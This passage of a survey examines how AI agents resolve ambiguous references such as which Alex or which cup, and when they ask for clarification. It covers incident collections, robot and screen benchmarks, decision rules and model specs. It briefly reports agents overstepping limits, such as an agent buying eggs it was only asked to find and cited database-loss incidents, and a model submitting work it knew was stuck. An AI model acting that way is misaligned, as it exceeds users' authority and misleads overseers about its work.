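| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |

There is no category for wrong targets. The nearest is boundary violation, the most common type, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked. Many of its 261 cases don't involve choosing between possible targets. In one, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In another, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen.

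A message to the wrong Alex would fit this category awkwardly, because the user did ask for an email and the agent sent just one. A coder might classify it as a boundary violation, since the user never authorised a message to Alex Kumar, or as an undetected failure if nobody noticed until he replied.

Wang and colleagues sort incidents by what a person could have seen, stopped or undone. They use PocketOS to illustrate "no timely intervention", Replit "insufficient control", Antigravity "no effective repair" and Kiro "overextension of delegated authority". These labels are reasonable for that purpose, but they don't show whether the agent picked the thing the user meant, so nobody can tell from the paper's counts how many incidents involved a wrong target.

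### Why the records give no rate

Even a perfect count of wrong targets in these collections wouldn't show how often agents choose wrongly. Let *N* be the number of tasks that people give to agents, *p* the chance that an agent acts on a wrong target, and *q* the chance that such a mistake ends up in a public collection. Then:

expected number of recorded cases = *N* × *p* × *q*

Suppose the collections held ten cases and one mistake in a thousand became public. Agents would then have made about 10,000 mistakes, which could mean an error rate of 1% over a million tasks or 0.01% over a hundred million. Nobody publishes the total number of tasks for all agents (*N*), and the share of mistakes that become public (*q*) is even harder to find out.

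The collections also omit incidents that the press has reported. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found. One collection has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both. If the collections had gathered their cases independently, that overlap would imply a total of 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 such incidents, of which they hold 30 between them. They probably draw on much of the same news coverage, so the true total could well be higher.

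A more complete collection would still over-represent damaging incidents, because *q* varies with the damage. When a founder loses a production database, both the founder and journalists have good reason to write about it. If an agent sends the launch plan to the wrong Alex, he may delete the email, and the user may never learn of the mistake.

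## Picking out objects in a room or on a screen

A household robot told to "bring the cup" has only what its camera shows, so it has to find the cups, count them and decide which one the user means. An agent that looks up "Alex" in a contact list, by contrast, gets back records with identifiers.

Suppose a kitchen has a red cup on the table, a white cup on the counter and a green cup on a shelf, and a user asks a robot for "the cup", meaning the green one. If the robot brings the red cup, it may never have seen the green one because a jug stood in front of it, in which case it should have looked around more. Or it may have seen all three and picked one without considering that the user could mean another, in which case it should have asked. A test that records only which cup the robot brought can't distinguish these two faults.

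### Counting the cups

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, describe a system, AmbiVer, that judges whether an instruction has a single clear meaning in a given room. It would handle "bring the cup" like this:

1. It splits the instruction into an action, "bring", and a target, "cup".
2. It picks about 100 frames from a video of the room, and an object detector draws a box around everything in them that looks like a cup.
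3. It merges boxes that seem to show the same cup from different angles. Each box gives a line of sight from the camera into the room, and two boxes can count as one cup if their lines pass within 30 centimetres of each other.
4. It keeps up to six candidates, with a clear picture of each, and makes a map of the room from above.
5. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, examines this evidence and decides whether the instruction is ambiguous.

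Without the merging step, accuracy fell from 66% to 59%, because one object filmed from two angles looked like two objects. The opposite mistake also seems possible. Two cups 10 centimetres apart are within the 30-centimetre limit, so the system could merge them and find no ambiguity.

Even when an agent knows how many objects the user means, the instruction may not identify which ones. In a kitchen with three cups, "the cup" fits all three. "The large cup" could fit two of them, depending on how big a cup must be to count as large. "The cup on the left" may pick out one cup for the user and a different one for a robot facing the other way.

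### Does the room settle the instruction?

Ding and colleagues' benchmark, Ambi3D, has 22,081 instructions for 703 real indoor scenes, and 52.5% of them are ambiguous. About a fifth of the ambiguous instructions are unclear only in the verb, as in "deal with the cup". The rest don't make clear which object is meant. The benchmark also includes instructions that only look ambiguous, such as one that refers to "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs.

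The systems below had no training on the benchmark. The last two columns show how often they were right when several objects of the named kind were present, and when the instruction was clear:

| System | All instructions | Several such objects | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48% | 3% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL | 57% | 28% | 78% |
| LLaVA-Video | 58% | 90% | 21% |
| LLaVA-3D | 64% | 60% | 54% |
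| AmbiVer | 66% | 54% | 68% |

None of these did very well, since a system that always answered "ambiguous" would score 52.5%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video labeled nearly everything clear, and LLaVA-Video labeled most things ambiguous.

AmbiVer finds and counts the candidate objects before a version of Qwen3-VL makes the final judgement. It caught 54% of the cases with several matching objects, compared with 28% for Qwen3-VL working from video frames. Some of the apparent failures to notice ambiguity were therefore failures to perceive the room correctly. The extra evidence also led AmbiVer to wrongly treat more of the clear instructions as ambiguous.

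Training on the benchmark raised the other systems' scores to between 77% and 83% on its test scenes, where AmbiVer scored 85%. Real rooms are probably harder, because Ding and colleagues kept only instructions that three annotators agreed on, which removed borderline cases.

### A robot that asks which cup

Ambi3D tests only whether a model can judge if an instruction is ambiguous. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to search a home, ask which object was meant and fetch it. The robot could ask about an object's appearance, location or size, as in "Is it the red cup?", and a language model that knew the target answered yes or no.

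They trained a small vision-language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for useful behaviour. The robot earned points for finishing the task, for steps towards it and for questions that helped to identify the object. It lost points for taking too long or asking too much. Here are the success rates in homes that the robot had not seen in training. The last column covers tasks with new forms of ambiguity, which needed more questions:

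| System | What it had to go on | Familiar ambiguity | New ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown worked examples | A complete written list of objects | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, shown worked examples | A written list of what it had found so far | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25% | 20% |
| Small model, trained on demonstrations | Camera images | 48% | 34% |
| Small model, trained with rewards | Camera images | 90% | 65% |

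The first two rows separate the two faults better than most studies do, because the model and the worked examples were the same in both. GPT-4o could choose good questions once it knew about all the cups, but it did much worse when it had to explore the home to learn what was there.

The reward for useful questions was essential. A robot rewarded only for success never succeeded, and one rewarded for success and intermediate steps had a 35% success rate on familiar kinds of ambiguity. The fully trained robot still asked about 2.6 times as many questions as the tasks required. Every task was ambiguous, so the results don't show whether the robot would avoid asking questions when the instruction was clear, such as a request for a cup in a kitchen with only one.

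### "Put the heated one in the sink"

*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tests robot planners that work from text alone, including an earlier conversation with the user. They produce a list of steps for a simulated robot. In one task, the user has been talking about a baked potato and then says to put "a heated one" in the sink, so the planner has to connect "one" with the potato.

The nine levels of difficulty combine three kinds of wording with three kinds of conversation. The wording may name objects throughout, use vague phrases only in the instruction, or use them everywhere after the first mention. The conversation may be complete, include a misleading name (such as a Mrs. Rose in a house that contains a rose), or include such a name and lack some details.

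These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan, a method for choosing a robot's next step. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the model restated the task before planning:

| Conversation | Objects named | Vague instruction | Vague throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47% → 59% | 30% → 34% | 22% → 29% |
| Misleading name | 45% → 59% | 30% → 33% | 21% → 29% |
| Misleading name, details missing | 50% → 56% | 29% → 30% | 21% → 25% |

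Vague wording did far more harm than a misleading name. Across the planners tested, it lowered success by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points. (The paper labels these figures as per cent, but its worked examples subtract one success rate from another.) With a complete conversation, Llama failed to identify the right object in 23% of tasks when the wording named the object and in 54% when the wording was vague throughout.

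To restate the task, the model uses the conversation to rewrite the instruction, perhaps as "put the heated potato in the sink", and then plans from the new version. This added 6.5 points on average. The gain was about 10 points when the user had already named the objects, but under 5 when the wording was vague. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than resolving references, perhaps from a shorter and simpler instruction. Restating can also hide a mistake, because if the model writes "plate" instead of "potato", the planner receives a clear instruction about the wrong object.

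Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models, on the grounds that robots often have to run their models on board. The conversation usually contained the answer, so the benchmark tests whether a planner can work out a reference, but not whether it notices that two objects fit the instruction. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), another text-only kitchen test, did include instructions that required a clarifying question, and most methods tested on it either always asked or never asked.

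### "Take that for me"

People often point at what they want and say very little. If the object is behind the robot, the robot needs to see the gesture and remember what is where the person is pointing.

*Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a real robot in a mock home. The robot had already toured the rooms and mapped 114 objects. When someone spoke from outside its view, it turned towards the sound. It then gave each mapped object three scores: how well it fit the words, how well its position suited the word for "that", and how close it was to a line from the speaker's eye through their wrist. The instructions were in Japanese, which has different words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both.

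The robot multiplies the scores:

P(object) ∝ P(words) × P(position) × P(pointing)

With the three cups, and invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Cup | Words | Position | Pointing | Combined, scaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| White | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Green | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

The gesture helps here, but the word "cup" doesn't. Multiplying the scores can eliminate the right object if one score is very low. For example, if the map lists the green cup as a bowl, accurate pointing may not be enough to select it.

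The robot passed the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which could choose one or ask the user a single question. People standing in the robot's place did the same task for comparison. There were 30 instructions of each kind:

| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question allowed | Person, no question | Person, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
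| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

Questions helped both people and the robot most when the instruction gave the least information. But without a question, the right object was among the robot's top five candidates for only 47% of the "bring me that" instructions. In the other cases, GPT-4o was choosing from a list that didn't contain the right object. The model also asked poor questions, such as repeatedly asking what the object was used for.

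When the user started out of view, having the robot turn towards the voice raised overall success from 32% to 53%. The robot located the voice correctly in every trial, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform in a noisy room. The map can also go out of date if somebody moves the doll after the tour.

Oyama and colleagues suggest that people did better partly because they could follow the speaker's gaze as well as the pointing arm. *IRIS* (2026) explores using eye movements to work out what people mean when they ask about pictures. In one example, two people each ask about "the mug" in a picture of two mugs. Knowing which mug each person was looking at could show which one they meant, without a clarifying question.

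### What colour is the bus?

If a photograph shows one blue bus and two red ones, "What colour is the bus?" has no single answer. *RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) contains 500 questions like this about ordinary photographs, chosen so that no single object stood out. Four people answered a sample of 25 questions, and 91% of their answers either asked which object was meant or covered several. The best model, GPT-4o, did so 43% of the time, almost always by covering several objects rather than asking.

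The models had often detected the other buses. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o mentioned several possible objects in 69% of its replies, but the three models tested this way each acknowledged the ambiguity in at most about 16% of their final answers. Su and Cardie found a similar gap with text-only questions.

When a model described just one object, it chose the largest or most central one about 77% of the time, while a random choice would do so about half the time. A robot with this bias would tend to bring whichever cup was nearest to its camera.

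A further 240 questions used generated pictures of two people in different T-shirts. When asked "What is the person wearing?", the models GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one case. When asked "What is the assertive person wearing?", they usually described only one, although nothing in the picture showed who was assertive. Most of their choices followed stereotypes, such as treating the man as the assertive one or the wheelchair user as the heroic one, though Molmo's choices were nearly balanced in the pictures of a man and a woman.

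The models above date from 2024, but *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) found that the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were still often overconfident. When shown several baseball bats, for example, they answered about one without asking which was meant. Under *AQuA*'s scoring, a model should list the answers when two or three objects fit and ask when many do. Where to draw that line is partly a matter of taste. In a check of 100 such cases, people's majority choice matched the benchmark's in only 64, so users would accept some of the replies it marks as wrong.

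*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, November 2026) reported that three newer models with about 8 billion parameters almost never asked for clarification unprompted. When one of them, Qwen3-VL, was told to ask if the object was unclear, it did so for 44% of ambiguous questions. Combining this instruction with steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, raised the rate to 92% but also produced needless requests for clarification. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict ambiguity from Qwen3-VL's internal state, and used its predictions to steer towards or away from asking. This raised the share of appropriate replies from 59% to 77% across the three models and two kinds of response, asking and listing.

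Larger models can do much better when the scene is simple. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes ambiguous questions such as "What shape is the metal object?" about a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned several objects in 79% of its answers to ambiguous questions about attributes and in 3% of its answers to clear ones. A few plain shapes are much easier to interpret than a street or a kitchen, so the 79% isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 43%.

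### Clicking the Save button

A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, as a person would. To carry out "click the Save button", it has to turn the phrase into something the computer can use. In one method, the model looks at a screenshot and returns coordinates, such as 1480 pixels across and 932 down. In another, the model receives a numbered list of the controls and returns a number. The list prevents the agent from missing the button by a few pixels. But if two open windows each have a Save button, neither method shows which one the user means, because both buttons have valid coordinates and valid numbers.

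Researchers use the term "grounding" for finding the object an instruction refers to. ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test of grounding, has about 1,600 tasks in professional software, on screens as large as 5120 by 2880 pixels. Each task has one target with a box around it, and the model succeeds if its click lands inside the box (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues) reported a score of 73.18% in November 2025. Newer systems have probably scored higher.

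A high score shows that a system can find small controls on a crowded screen, but not that it would notice a second Save button, because each task, like a Winograd schema, has only one right answer. Developers also try to remove ambiguous instructions from these tests. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), the second version of the original ScreenSpot corrected ambiguous instructions along with other errors.

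Training data goes through similar cleaning. *BiGrounder* (2026) prompts a model to check each instruction and write an unambiguous one. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) requires descriptions to distinguish look-alikes, for instance by specifying the X on the row for "Report.pptx". This is sensible when the writer already knows the target, but it leaves few training instructions like the ones users type.

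Some systems also rewrite the user's instruction. In *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), one model finds the target and rewrites the instruction to add details such as the target's location and clarify ambiguous terms. A second model then produces the click. If the screen has two Save buttons, the first model has to guess which one the user means, and the second receives a precise description of that button with no sign that the original instruction was ambiguous. The same risk arises when a robot restates its task.

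An agent can find the right button and still take the wrong action if it overlooks what the button does in the current context. *HATS* (2026) points out that a Save button can do different things depending on whether the user is editing a record or creating one.

Some screen tests include instructions that match nothing on the screen. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) changes details of an instruction so that it no longer describes the original control. In an example from *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), the agent is asked to click the blue button, but the button is red, so the agent should stop.

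Instructions that fit several controls are harder to find. *GlassGround* (2026) reviews eight grounding benchmarks and doesn't describe any of them as testing this. *ElderBench* (2026), based on older people's requests to phone agents, comes closest. It classes 12.85% of the requests as referentially ambiguous, including "Add this number to the blacklist". But the label means that the words alone don't identify the number, so the request is clear if the screen shows only one.

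### Which fault each test can detect

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) keeps two of these problems apart by design. One set of its instructions assumes an object that isn't in the picture, and another could refer to any of several similar objects. The other tests differ in what they require:

| Test | Must the system find the objects? | Can several things fit? | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
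| REI-Bench | No, it works from text | Yes, but context usually settles it | Working out vague references |
| Ambi3D | Yes | Yes, in some cases | Noticing ambiguity, which also depends on seeing |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot | Yes, except with the complete list | Yes, always | Searching, asking and fetching together |
| Oyama and colleagues' robot | Partly, since it has a stored map | Yes | Combining words, gestures and memory |
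| RACQUET | Yes, but they are easy to see | Yes, always | Acknowledging ambiguity |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Yes, and they may be tiny | No, each task has one target | Finding the control |
| VenusBench-GD, altered instructions | Yes | No, nothing should fit | Declining to click |

A test of whether agents notice ambiguity on a screen would need pairs of screenshots, such as one with a single Save button and one with two. Given the same instruction to click Save, the agent should click the button in the first screenshot and ask which button the user means in the second.

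## Deciding whether and when to ask

A user tells an agent to send Alex the confidential launch plan, and the agent is 90% sure the user means Alex Chen. It could send the plan now or ask "Alex Chen?" first. The better choice depends on how much harm sending the plan to the wrong person would do and how much trouble asking would cause.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best candidate is the referent, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong target, and *c* the cost of asking. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. An agent that asks and gets a correct answer loses only *c*. It should therefore ask when

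(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

and act without asking only if

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose a question costs the user one minute, opening the wrong file wastes two, and sending a confidential email to the wrong person does as much harm as losing fifty. With *p* at 0.9:

| Action | *L* | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Lowest *p* for acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Open it |
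| Send a confidential email | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | Ask |

The agent is equally sure of its target in both cases, but it should ask only about the email. A confidence-and-margin gate with the same settings for every action would treat the two alike.

The rule assumes that asking always leads to the right target. In practice, the user may misread the question or click "yes" without looking. If *e* is the chance that the agent still has the wrong target after asking, then asking costs *c* + *eL*, and it is worthwhile only when

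(1 − *p* − *e*)*L* > *c*

For the confidential email, the question is worth asking as long as fewer than 8% of answers are wrong. If 10% or more are wrong, the user's answers are no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so no value of *L* makes the question worthwhile. Sending the email, with an expected loss of 5, is then the better of the two options the formula compares, but the agent would do better to try a third, such as searching for more evidence about who is working on the launch.

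Users can reverse some mistakes, which lowers the cost of making them. If *r* is the chance that the user notices a mistake in time to undo it, and *u* is the cost of undoing it, then the expected cost of a wrong target is

*L*′ = *ru* + (1 − *r*)*L*

Suppose an agent is about to move a folder to the trash. Permanently losing the wrong folder would be a loss of 50, and having to restore it would be a loss of 2. If the user would notice the mistake 90% of the time, *L*′ is 6.8. At *p* = 0.9 the expected loss is 0.68, so the agent should go ahead. If the user would notice only 80% of the time, *L*′ is 11.6 and the expected loss is 1.16, so the agent should ask.

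### Why the numbers are hard to get

A model's confidence is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%. An agent that reports 99% but is right only 90% of the time would send the confidential email, because 0.99 is above the minimum of 0.98. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of such measures, describes language models' raw confidence as often unreliable. Calibration is harder to check when the stakes are higher. An action with an *L* of 1,000 requires a probability of 0.999, and a developer would need hundreds of cases with known answers to tell a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

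Harm is also hard to estimate, and using a single *L* ignores that some wrong targets are much worse than others. Suppose the remaining 10% is split between Alex Kumar (9%) and a journalist called Alex in the user's contacts (1%). If sending the plan to Kumar causes a loss of 5 and sending it to the journalist causes a loss of 2,000, the expected loss is 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 20.45, nearly all of it from the least likely candidate. Developers can't assume that agents already account for such differences, since the agents in UnderSpecBench behaved much the same whether or not the damage would fall on a shared system.

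Like the confidence-and-margin gate, the cost rule can fail when the search misses a candidate. If the search misses Chen, the agent may assign Kumar a probability of 0.99 and send him the plan without asking.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that compares a model's confidence with cases where the right answer is known, so a developer doesn't have to rely on that confidence alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots. In one example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

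KnowNo works like this:

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five, and the system reads off the probability it gives to each.
3. Beforehand, the developers have done the same for *N* past scenarios whose right answers they know. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model had little confidence in it.
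4. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called *q̂*, and ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept.
5. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks.

With 19 past scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 15%, the position is (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th score is 0.7, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot uses it without asking.

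The method guarantees that the set contains the right option at least 85% of the time, provided the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. The new scenario's score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and the right option stays in the set for 17 of them. The 85% figure is an average over possible collections of past scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such collections.

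This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A worse model gets a lower threshold, so it has to ask more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues found that a robot planning with Google's PaLM 2 chose the right action 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, was also right 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of trials. Without help, PaLM 2 was right 62% of the time.

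The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the old ones, that the person answers correctly, and that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects. The robot must also be able to carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen test, it completed only 76% of the tasks, although it chose correctly in 87%.

For an office agent, the first assumption is probably the most doubtful. A threshold calibrated in one company may not suit another with many more shared names. The guarantee is also an average, so an agent could meet an 85% target by being right about nearly every file and wrong about many recipients. A developer could calibrate emails separately and set a lower failure rate for them, but this takes more data. Limiting failures to one in a thousand requires at least 999 past cases. With fewer, the position in step 4 is past the end of the list, and the agent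 has to ask every time.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) later applied the method to conversation. A chatbot keeps asking for clarification until a model's ambiguity score for the question falls below a threshold. The method guarantees that the final question is unambiguous with a chosen probability. Choosing a higher probability leads to more requests for clarification.

### How often agents ask

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask for clarification unprompted. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, and wrote one complete version of each and six with gaps. The gaps were in the goal, the context (including which records or sources to use), or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do, and the information was either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run in four harnesses, attempted every version three times,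 for 20,160 runs.

Nobody answered the agents' requests. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of each run containing a request with the same agent's average result on the complete version:

| Gap | Asked | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
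| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. In the ambiguous-context tasks, which most resemble a choice between two people named Alex, they asked in fewer than one in eight runs. Their requests covered only about 13% of the failures that complete information could have prevented. The estimates are generous because they assume that one request would recover everything the task description left out.

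Agents asked about missing goals and context more often than about ambiguous ones, presumably because an agent can act on one reading of an ambiguous instruction but may have nothing to work from when the information is missing. They rarely asked about missing constraints, probably because they had no sign that a constraint existed. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints but violated an unstated constraint in every task they finished.

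Huang, Li and colleagues found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). But almost all of the difference between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, the rate varied less between harnesses (0.9 points) than between models (2.7 points). The choice of harness can therefore matter a great deal, but the evidence for this comes from a single harness.

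### Early and late answers

An answer is less useful once the agent has done work that depends on it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly its value falls. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task variants and had a simulated user supply it at a set point, as if the user had just remembered it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

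The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use tools. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The columns from 10% to 90% show how far through the expected number of actions the information arrived:

| Missing information | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
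| Input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |

"Input" means which data source to use, so it is closer than "goal" to a question about a target. An early answer recovered about half of the lost success, and an answer at 30% or later made little difference. At 90%, it seems to have done harm, perhaps by sending the agent back to redo work it could no longer finish. Gulati and colleagues conclude more generally that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their own results on coding tasks mostly contradict this. On those tasks, success with missing inputs was 75% when the answer came at 90% and 63% when it never came. The groups are also small, with 28 combinations of task and model in the "input" row and 18 in the "goal" row.

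In a separate test, three models could ask at any time during 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. But their estimates of the best time come mainly from the other benchmarks, and these sessions used office tasks on which even an early answer about the goal had made no measurable difference.

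At the very start of a task, an agent may not yet know what it needs to ask. The name "Alex" doesn't look ambiguous until a search returns two people. The best time to ask which target the user meant is therefore probably after the search and before the first action that depends on the result.

### Missed questions and irrelevant ones

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about gaps in a task that they can find only by working on it. One task asks about a player's "dominance rating", and the agent discovers that several database columns could match the term. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, and most contain three to five gaps. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks without looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to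 11%.

Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned one of the planted gaps. Trinh and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a gap. A combined score, Ask-F1, punishes an agent that does badly on either:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

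If an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. Here are the results for current models at the time, with tasks counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| Model and type of task | Recall | Precision | Solved | Solved with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 14% | 55% | 5% | 86% |
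| GPT-5.4, database | 23% | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 59% | 36% | 35% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 61% | 54% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 24% | 57% | 2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 27% | 52% | 1% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 36% | 48% | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 35% | 26% | 9% | 69% |

The models missed most of the gaps in software tasks, and about half of their questions overall were irrelevant. Even when a model noticed a gap, it didn't always ask about it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

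The low success rates overstate how much everyday work would suffer, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Every task had at least one gap, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents interrupt users whose instructions are clear.

Ask-F1 also does not account for the stakes. The agent with 50 questions and four useful answers asks 12.5 questions for each gap it closes. That would be far too many if the gaps concerned which file to open, but well worth it if each gap would otherwise lead to a fifty-minute mistake.

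### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. Training raised recall, precision and the number of tasks solved. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

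A question can be relevant and still be useless. If the only two flights available are with the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers won't help the agent to choose, but asking when they have to arrive might. This example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, who trained a model to predict what a question would add. From the same point in a task, they ran the agent several times with a question and several times without, then compared the results:

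value of the question = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this difference, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero. This is the cost rule with measured results in place of the costs and probabilities. The researchers kept updating the controller while they trained the agent, because the agent needs to ask less as it gets better at guessing.

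With Qwen3 4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. On travel planning, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the best alternative, and it correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification 84% of the time, compared with 77%. Its lead on telecoms help desk tasks was under one point, too small to mean much. Without the controller, the agent still scored 59% on travel planning, keeping most of its gain.

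All of this training used simulated users, which was hard to avoid because nobody can put a real user back in the same situation and ask again. The controller also chooses from a fixed set of questions, and it penalizes questions for taking up the user's time only where the benchmark does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method works with real people, who may change their minds.

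### What developers and courts expect

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). One risk it considered was that a user who says "clean up my desktop" could lose all the files on it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI said it expects agents with underspecified instructions to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

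OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part covers how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone wants. If the memories are accurate, models could resolve many ambiguous references this way without asking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

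Anthropic gives more direct advice about timing in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to find a way to ask while it keeps working, or to make choices that people can easily see and reverse. It says the best time to pause is usually just before a potentially destructive action. Both companies leave the model to judge how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be.

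English courts have long had to decide how human agents should handle unclear orders. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They sent about 400 tons, and he refused to accept it. The House of Lords sided with the agents. Under this ruling, if an order can be read in two ways and an agent honestly acts on one reading, the person who gave the order can't reject the result by saying they meant the other.

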